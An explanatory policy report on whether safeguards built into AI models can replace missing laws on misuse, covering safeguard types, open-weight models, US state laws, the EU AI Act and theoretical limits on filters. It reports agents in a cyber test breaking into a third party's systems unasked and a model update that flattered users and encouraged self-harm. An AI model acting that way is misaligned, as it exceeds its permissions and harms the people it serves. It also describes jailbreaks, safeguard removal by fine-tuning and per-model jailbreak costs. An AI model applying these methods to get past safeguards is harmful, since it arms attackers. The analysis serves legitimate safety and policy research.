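# Can safeguards built into AI models replace missing laws on misuse?

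## Misuse, legal controls and the safeguards built into AI models

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's deliberate use of an AI model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Governments can act against it through legal controls, which are binding, enforced public rules on who may develop, release, obtain or use a model and for what. AI developers act against it through model-level safeguards, which are technical measures, in the model or in the system that serves it, intended to prevent misuse. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, noted that most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Where no law stops a company from offering or releasing a model that can help with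 an attack, the question is whether the model's safeguards can replace such a law.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. Before the download opened, two government bodies that test models, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined what Kimi K3 could do in a cyberattack. They published their findings as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 trailed the best models in the comparison. TechInformed reported that on 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so on 20 of them on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in the tests, and Moonshot still opened the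 download.

### Misuse and other kinds of harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. They acknowledge that people disagree about what is harmful, so they consider only cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm. Biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure are among the clearest such cases.

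In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) classify AI risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. They call it misuse when the user is the adversary, and misalignment when the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. An AI system makes a mistake if, for example, it burns out a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper's definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's intent, so it assumes a developer who objects. Laws also have to deal with developers who do not care or who sell to attackers, so Anderljung and Hazell's wider definition is better for comparing safeguards with laws.

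The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because the remedies differ. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards for a model with very strong hacking abilities, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe harm. The company had recently dealt with a case of unauthorised action, in which AI agents taking one of its cyber tests broke into a third party's systems although no attacker had asked them to. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that even future general AI systems aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk.

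A model supplies only part of what an attacker needs. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain" in which a person acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the act, the act causes harm, and others respond. For example, someone who uses an AI system to design a toxin must still obtain the ingredients and make it before it can harm anyone. Safeguards in a model affect only the AI part of the start of this chain, while laws can also restrict the ingredients and punish the offender afterwards.

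How much AI adds to the risk of misuse depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools available. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 text from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reported that the models of the day gave no uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what the internet already offered. By August 2026 this had changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's assessments showed its model Claude Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. A missing or broken barrier is therefore more dangerous than it was two years earlier.

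### Five functions of a working legal control

Chemical regulation is an example of legal control. Since 2021, the European Union (2019) has applied common rules to explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that people can also turn into bombs. For example, members of the public may not have hydrogen peroxide at concentrations above 12%, unless their country licenses them to have it at up to 35%. The rules have five functions, each with a counterpart for AI models.

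| Function | Rules on explosives precursors | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the harmful act | The public may not acquire, possess or use listed chemicals above set concentrations | Keeping real help with an attack out of an attacker's hands |
| Binding every developer | All suppliers have the same duties, online and offline | Covering every company that releases a capable model, including unwilling ones |
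| Telling authorised users from others | Authorities may license people with a legitimate need; sellers check the identity, trade and intended use of business customers | Serving the vaccine researcher and the network defender while turning the attacker away |
| Assigning responsibility | Sellers keep customer records for 18 months, inspectors can demand them, and states set penalties | Making an identifiable person or company answer for harm |
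| Detecting, correcting or withdrawing what fails | Suppliers report suspicious deals and significant thefts within 24 hours; authorities can revoke licences and restrict further chemicals | Noticing misuse, repairing a broken safeguard, taking a dangerous model out of use |

Several details of the regulation would carry over to AI. It covers supply that is free of charge, and a similar rule for AI would cover companies that give their models away. Its duties extend along the supply chain. A wholesaler has to tell the next dealer about the restrictions, and online marketplaces also have to report suspicious transactions. Because criminals switch substances quickly, a member state may restrict an unlisted chemical on its own initiative, and the European Commission can then extend the reporting duty to that chemical across the Union.

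Correcting a legal list takes time, though, and a company that controls its own servers can correct a safeguard much faster. In a parallel case, the European Union Drugs Agency in 2025 assessed a group of chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and the resulting controls on nine of them apply from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). Anthropic, by comparison, rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it within several weeks.

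Law has the advantage in coverage. Bengio and colleagues point out that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt them. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

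The five functions can therefore serve as a test for both safeguards and laws. A safeguard replaces a law only to the extent that it performs these functions. A law fails the test if nobody enforces it or if it does not apply to the developer in question.

### Where each safeguard acts

Developers build a model in stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which sets its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually far less of it, that shapes how the model behaves. Safeguards can act on the training data, on the weights, or on the server that runs the finished model.

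Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous material, such as texts on biological threats, from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports experiments in which filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to later tampering as the best defences added after pretraining did. Filtering is harder to apply where dangerous and useful knowledge largely overlap, as in computer security.

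In refusal training, the developer adjusts a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. The model keeps the underlying knowledge, so a user may still reach it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works only once.

Unlearning also changes the weights, by training a finished model to lose, or stop showing, specified knowledge. Shah and colleagues say that removing a dangerous capability would be ideal but has so far been technically elusive, and warn that it may damage too many beneficial uses to be practical.

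Tamper-resistant training, another measure in the weights, is meant to keep a safeguard working after someone tampers with the model. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings, for example by fine-tuning, so that its safeguards stop working. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On that view, the realistic goal is to make tampering require more resources.

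Classifier safeguards run on the server and block harmful requests or answers. The classifier is either a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal activity. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5. Classifiers also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because beneficial and dangerous research can look alike. The August 2026 update cut the number of diverted requests by about 85% in the company's tests, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

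### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model is one that users can reach only through the servers of its developer or a cloud company. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Some companies offer an arrangement between the two, in which customers can fine-tune a model that never leaves the company's servers.

A company that hosts its model can perform several of the five functions. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse, and at first limits Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company releases a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. This is a private version of licensing, in which the company decides who has a legitimate need. Under the explosives rules, a public authority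 makes that decision for members of the public, and applicants can appeal.

Open release has benefits that a host cannot match. Bengio and colleagues include among them independent safety research, adaptation to minority languages and to tasks such as medical note-taking, and being able to keep sensitive data on one's own machine. But Casper and colleagues describe four ways in which open release changes the position of the safeguards.

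Whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off the filters around it. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, and UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that this helps against accidents and unsophisticated users, but users don't have to keep it running. Preventing misuse then depends on whatever safeguards the developer has built into the weights.

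Users can also alter the weights. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can bring out harmful behaviour. Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training all have to withstand such changes. Data filtering does too, because an attacker can try to teach the model what the developer left out.

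Nobody can recall every copy of a model that has been published or stolen. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update of OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from one platform. Platforms can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep it and pass it on. The comparison with chemicals fails here because a model file can be copied without limit, unlike a stolen drum of acid.

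Nobody can centrally monitor how an open-weight model is used. A host sees requests and accounts, and can investigate a customer or cut one off. The publisher of an open-weight model generally sees neither, so it loses most of the means of telling authorised users from others and of detecting misuse as it happens. Responsibility is also harder to assign, since several parties in different countries may have modified a model before it causes harm. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable in such cases, and no training method can settle that question.

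Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. UK AISI tested two of the strongest, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on separate hacking skills and on longer attacks against simulated networks. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* gives a range of 3 to 12 months across capabilities. An attacker refused by a hosted model can therefore expect an open-weight model of similar ability within about a year, perhaps sooner for cyber work.

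## What the law and company commitments require in late 2026

Criminal law on misuse is old and fairly complete. It punishes attackers, usually after the harm or the attempt. Other laws give developers duties that apply before anyone has misused a model. Most of these duties took effect in 2025 or later, and in the United States they mainly concern what a company has to publish.

A law of this kind can require that a safeguard exists, that it meets a measured standard, or only that the company describes it publicly. A description helps outsiders judge a company, but it can be accurate even if the safeguard is weak.

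### Criminal law and rules on tools

Hacking is a crime whether or not the hacker uses AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing federal statutes on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. Another federal statute makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, punishable by up to life in prison.

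These statutes make the attacker responsible and presumably deter some people. They have less effect on attackers who are abroad or who do not expect to survive. They also do not generally require a developer to act against a particular attack it knows nothing about.

Some rules cover other things an attacker needs, such as the DNA for a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the sequence and the customer. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required only buyers with federal research money to use suppliers that screened, so it did not oblige a supplier with only private customers to screen anyone. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline.

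Rules on sexual abuse images come closer to regulating the AI tool itself. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Act places no duty on the developer of the model that produced the image. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence depends on what the tool is for, so it would not normally cover the developer of a general image model that somebody else adapts.

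### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the largest general-purpose models. All three laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors and decides whether a model is ready for release. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a short report with each new model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

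SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and then follow that description. It does not require any particular safeguard or set the number of attacks a safeguard must withstand. A developer could apparently comply with modest safeguards if it described them honestly and used them. California State Assembly staff called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and described it as much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

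New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. They differ from SB 53 mainly in their deadlines, registration and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
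| Deadline where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes the company's methods "in detail", and forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Filing it does not depend on the model's safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, a full year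 of penalties would be less than 0.1% of revenue.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

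The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that these terms are in the act the governor signed on July 6, 2026.

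The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework and followed it, as the act requires, and assesses its internal controls. The act sets no level of resistance to jailbreaks or tampering for the auditor to test against, so a company can pass the audit with weak safeguards. The audit is still worth having, because a company's claim to have applied a safeguard is otherwise hard to check.

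### Misuse that the state laws leave out

All three laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it covers misuse unevenly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". One of the most obvious kinds of misuse, a hacker directing each stage of an attack with a model's help, therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

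The reporting duties in the state laws also start late, often only after harm has occurred. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk and a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, but it includes a newly discovered universal jailbreak only if serious harm follows. The European rules on explosives precursors require early reports of suspicious transactions, but the state laws have no equivalent duty to report a suspicious user or a broken safeguard.

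The laws cover open-weight models because they define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. The developer of a large open-weight model must publish the same documents as a company that hosts its own model. But the laws do not require an open-weight model's safeguards to survive fine-tuning, and they require a developer to describe how it secures the weights only until it releases them.

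Smaller companies have fewer duties and mostly face no fines. The main penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenues below $500 million has reporting duties but generally faces no fine for breaching them. The laws don't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

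### Federal testing by agreement

The executive order of June also set up a way for the federal government to test models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order does not require developers to have safeguards, describe them, or fix any that fail the government's tests. Because the threshold is based on cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons would not be covered.

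Officials completed the testing framework in August. They told companies that it would not apply to open-weight models for now, according to 高's article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Companies that met with officials received the framework's details, but the White House had still not released them to the public as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

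The government has sometimes pressed companies harder than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June it issued an export-control order against Anthropic. It also got OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case, as 高 reports. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the outlet that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Five Democratic senators objected that companies needed clear public rules instead of changing instructions. Such pressure can stop a particular release, but a developer cannot know in advance what standard its safeguards have to meet.

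### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states, and the act sets no minimum revenue for developers. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act therefore requires safeguards where the risk warrants them, although it sets no numerical standard.

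A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the act. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, for the way they release the model. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories can reach different conclusions about similar models. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the act's duties in some other way.

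Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this maximum is far above the American one. Models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

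The act exempts models under free and open-source licences from several documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that "free and open-source" is ambiguous. Most open-weight models would lose the exemption under a strict reading that requires the training data too, while a loose reading might let some dangerous ones escape scrutiny. Because of the systemic-risk exception, the most capable models cannot use the exemption on either reading, so the ambiguity matters more for smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

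Releasing a model's weights creates a more serious problem. De Gregorio points out that the draft code's commitments on monitoring models and securing unreleased weights do not address the risks once the weights are public. The final code takes account of part of this problem. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, on documentation and on warning downstream users, because misuse of these models is hard to monitor. An order to recall an open-weight model could remove it from European platforms and from companies that obey the Commission, but not from an attacker's computer.

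The act also applies to foreign developers. De Gregorio notes that making a model available in the EU is enough, for example by publishing it on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI can have duties under the act, though the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe. China's own rules, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that these rules mainly covered content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and dealt less with testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour.

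### What companies have promised

Company policies are often more specific about misuse than the laws are. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release of a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. Both policies require safeguards, but each company decides whether its own are good enough.

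OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause has a reasonable basis, because a strict safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can use an equally capable unprotected model. But it also means that the least careful developer can affect how much protection the others provide, a problem that a law binding every developer would address.

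Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. The new version drops that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the stronger measures in the industry-wide part. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong mitigations, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The company kept many of its safeguards and added regular public reports on risk.

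Other companies had promised less from the start. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, in which it had not promised to publish one. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had published only a framework for moderating inputs. The researchers conclude that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

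At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with President Trump that concentrates on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and, in the phrase CBS News reported, "morally binding" (*Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). No Chinese developer signed it, although the two leading open-weight models that UK AISI tested are Chinese.

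SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable by letting California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The company still writes that framework and can change it without the state's approval, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. If the framework contains a clause like OpenAI's, the company can loosen its safeguards under that clause without breaking the framework. SB 53 therefore gives California little power over a company that drops a safeguard openly, although the state can fine one that does so secretly.

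### The remaining gaps

The table compares these laws and promises with the five functions of a working legal control. "Law" includes duties that apply in only one jurisdiction.

| Function | Covered by law | Covered by promise | Covered by nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the harmful act | In part: the EU requires mitigation of systemic risks; California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks | Safeguards before release, at a level the company chooses | A measured standard for how well a safeguard must work |
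| Binding every developer | In part: the EU covers models offered there, with the strictest duties above its risk threshold; the state laws mainly bind large developers | Only companies that sign or publish a policy | Unwilling developers outside the reach of these laws |
| Telling authorised users from others | No general duty to check users | Restricted access to some hosted models | Any check on who downloads or runs an open-weight model |
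| Assigning responsibility | Attackers answer under criminal law; developers answer for breaking their duties, including false statements in the American states | Internal controls and board oversight | A specific rule in the state laws making developers pay for harm that users cause |
| Detecting, correcting or withdrawing what fails | In part: incident reports; the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal | Monitoring and repair of hosted models | Recovery of downloaded copies; in the American states, a duty to report a broken safeguard before serious harm |

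## Theoretical arguments about what a model can prevent

The American and European laws in force in late 2026 do not specify how well a safeguard must work. Theory can help by setting an upper limit on what a law could reasonably demand. Some limits apply to any model, however well its developer trains it, because the model lacks information about its users or because users can alter it. Others arise because an attacker can choose among many models, whose developers have different reasons to protect them.

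### Context outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the case against relying on the model itself in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an answer causes harm often depends on who asked for it and what that person does with it.
2. The model does not have these facts, and an attacker can simply leave them out.
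3. Without them, the model can prevent the harm only by refusing everyone who makes a similar request, including people with good reasons.
4. Defences against misuse therefore have to be mainly outside the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write anything usable for phishing would have to refuse to write any email. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are better placed to stop the attack.

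Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about general laboratory work, and legitimate biologists ask them too. Their essay also relied on dangerous information being easy to find online. That point is weaker now that Claude Fable 5 can give significant uplift, but attackers and biologists still ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's initial block on almost all biology requests came close to the blanket refusal that they said a developer would need.

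The argument has exceptions, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor point out. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever the user intends, so a model should refuse to produce it. They also consider refusing to generate any nude images a worthwhile tradeoff, even though the model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues more broadly that some interventions work best in the model, and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it.

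A model can prevent some misuse without knowing anything about the user, by refusing a request from everyone, as long as the possible harm is extreme. Suppose a fraction p of the people who send a certain request are attackers, helping an attacker does harm H on average, and helping anyone else brings a benefit B. Refusal is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B. For example, if one sender in 100,000 is an attacker, refusal is worthwhile once the harm is about 100,000 times the benefit to an ordinary user. This could well be true of detailed help with a pandemic virus, but it is clearly false of help with an email.

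A company that hosts its model can also recover some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to judge an account, which may have sent hundreds of requests, than a single request. Investigators can also work backwards from an attack, and the risk of prosecution may deter some attackers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive dual-use answers, which have both harmless and harmful applications. All these measures depend on the host, so they don't work when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

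### Harmful wholes and harmless parts

Even a filter that judged every answer correctly would not prevent all misuse. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a procedure that passes a text if it belongs to a set of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Some harmful things consist of parts that each have ordinary uses. A filter that permits the parts may let a user who understands how they fit together assemble the whole, while a filter that blocks them also blocks their ordinary uses. The paper concludes that no filter can guarantee safety without severely restricting what the model can be used for.

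This result does not depend on any flaw in the filter, so better training cannot remove the problem. How much a user gains depends on what they already know. A skilled attacker gains most, while a beginner gains less unless the model also supplies the missing understanding.

Glukhov and colleagues derive another limit from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It shows that no general method can always tell from a program's text whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. A filter meant to block all malicious code will therefore make mistakes on some programs. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but the long struggle to detect viruses suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

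Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits on filters that operate outside a model, without access to its internal workings. One theorem assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time. If so, there are models for which no filter much faster than the model can tell some harmful requests from innocent ones. The restriction to faster filters is reasonable, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter. Another theorem shows that in some cases no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.

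These theorems prove that such models can exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will never fail. But the theorems give no estimate of how often a real filter fails, which only testing can measure. They also don't cover classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, which some developers already use.

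Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating model misuse like other computer security problems that nobody can solve completely, by using access controls and monitoring users. Monitoring helps only as far as a host can link activity to the same user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that strong identity checks make such links easier to find but reduce access and privacy.

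### Retraining and the cost of tampering

As Casper and colleagues argue, enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in a model's weights. Removing a safeguard never has to cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker could replace every weight. Developers can only try to make removal expensive, up to that limit.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) formalizes this aim. Let f(t) be a model's measured harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and let φ be the highest level the defender accepts.

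- Strong resistance means that f(t) ≤ φ for every t, so the model stays acceptable however long the attacker trains it.
- Weak resistance means that f(t) ≤ φ only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker can afford.

The definitions assume an attacker who cannot afford to train a capable model from scratch. For attackers who can, the paper suggests controls on computing power instead. It also requires the protected model to stay about as good at harmless tasks and the protection to work against harmful data the defender has not seen. Ideally, people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, because otherwise many users with no bad intentions would have a reason to remove the protection.

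Recent work still aims for weak resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), from November, presents a method that slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and stronger resistance reduces overall performance.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model, so that an attacker has nothing to unlock, does not guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by constructing a model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single training step. This is possible because the speed of relearning depends on how a model responds to training as well as on what it knows at release. An artificial example cannot show that removal usually fails, but Rosati and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found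 that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or reverse.

Making safeguards harder to remove would still stop some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can make removal hard enough to matter. Even if a model withstands thousands of training steps, they write, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether obtaining suitable training data would be a serious obstacle.

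Only one person has to do the work of removing a safeguard, because that person can then publish the altered model for everyone else to download. A tamper-resistant model therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, which is much harder than withstanding a typical attacker.

### The least guarded model

Attackers can also choose which model to use. Suppose that an attack requires a certain level of capability, and consider all the models at or above that level that an attacker could obtain. For each model i, let a_i be the cost of access, such as a subscription or rented computers, and let b_i be the cost of getting past the safeguards. An attacker who knows these costs pays the lowest total:

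C = min over i of (a_i + b_i)

A better safeguard raises C only if it protects the model that is currently cheapest to misuse, and only up to the cost of misusing the next cheapest model.

In an example with invented figures, only one model is capable enough for the attack at first, and misusing it costs $500. A new safeguard raises the cost to $20,000. Six months later, another company releases an equally capable model without safeguards, which costs $300 to obtain and run.

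| Period | Attacker's cost without the new safeguard | Attacker's cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | $500 | $20,000 |
| After the unguarded model appears | $300 | $300 |

The safeguard makes the attack cost 40 times as much for six months. After that it makes no difference, and this would be true even if it had raised the cost to $1 million. The benefit would have been smaller if a third model had been available throughout for $2,000, because the safeguard would then have raised the attacker's cost only from $500 to $2,000.

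Real models differ by this much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four hosted models. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all the areas tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so they are not market prices. Still, by these estimates, an attacker who could use any of the four models would need to spend only $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spent on their safeguards.

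An open release can also make other models easier to misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use open-weight models to identify vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. The formula's entries for open and closed models are therefore not entirely independent.

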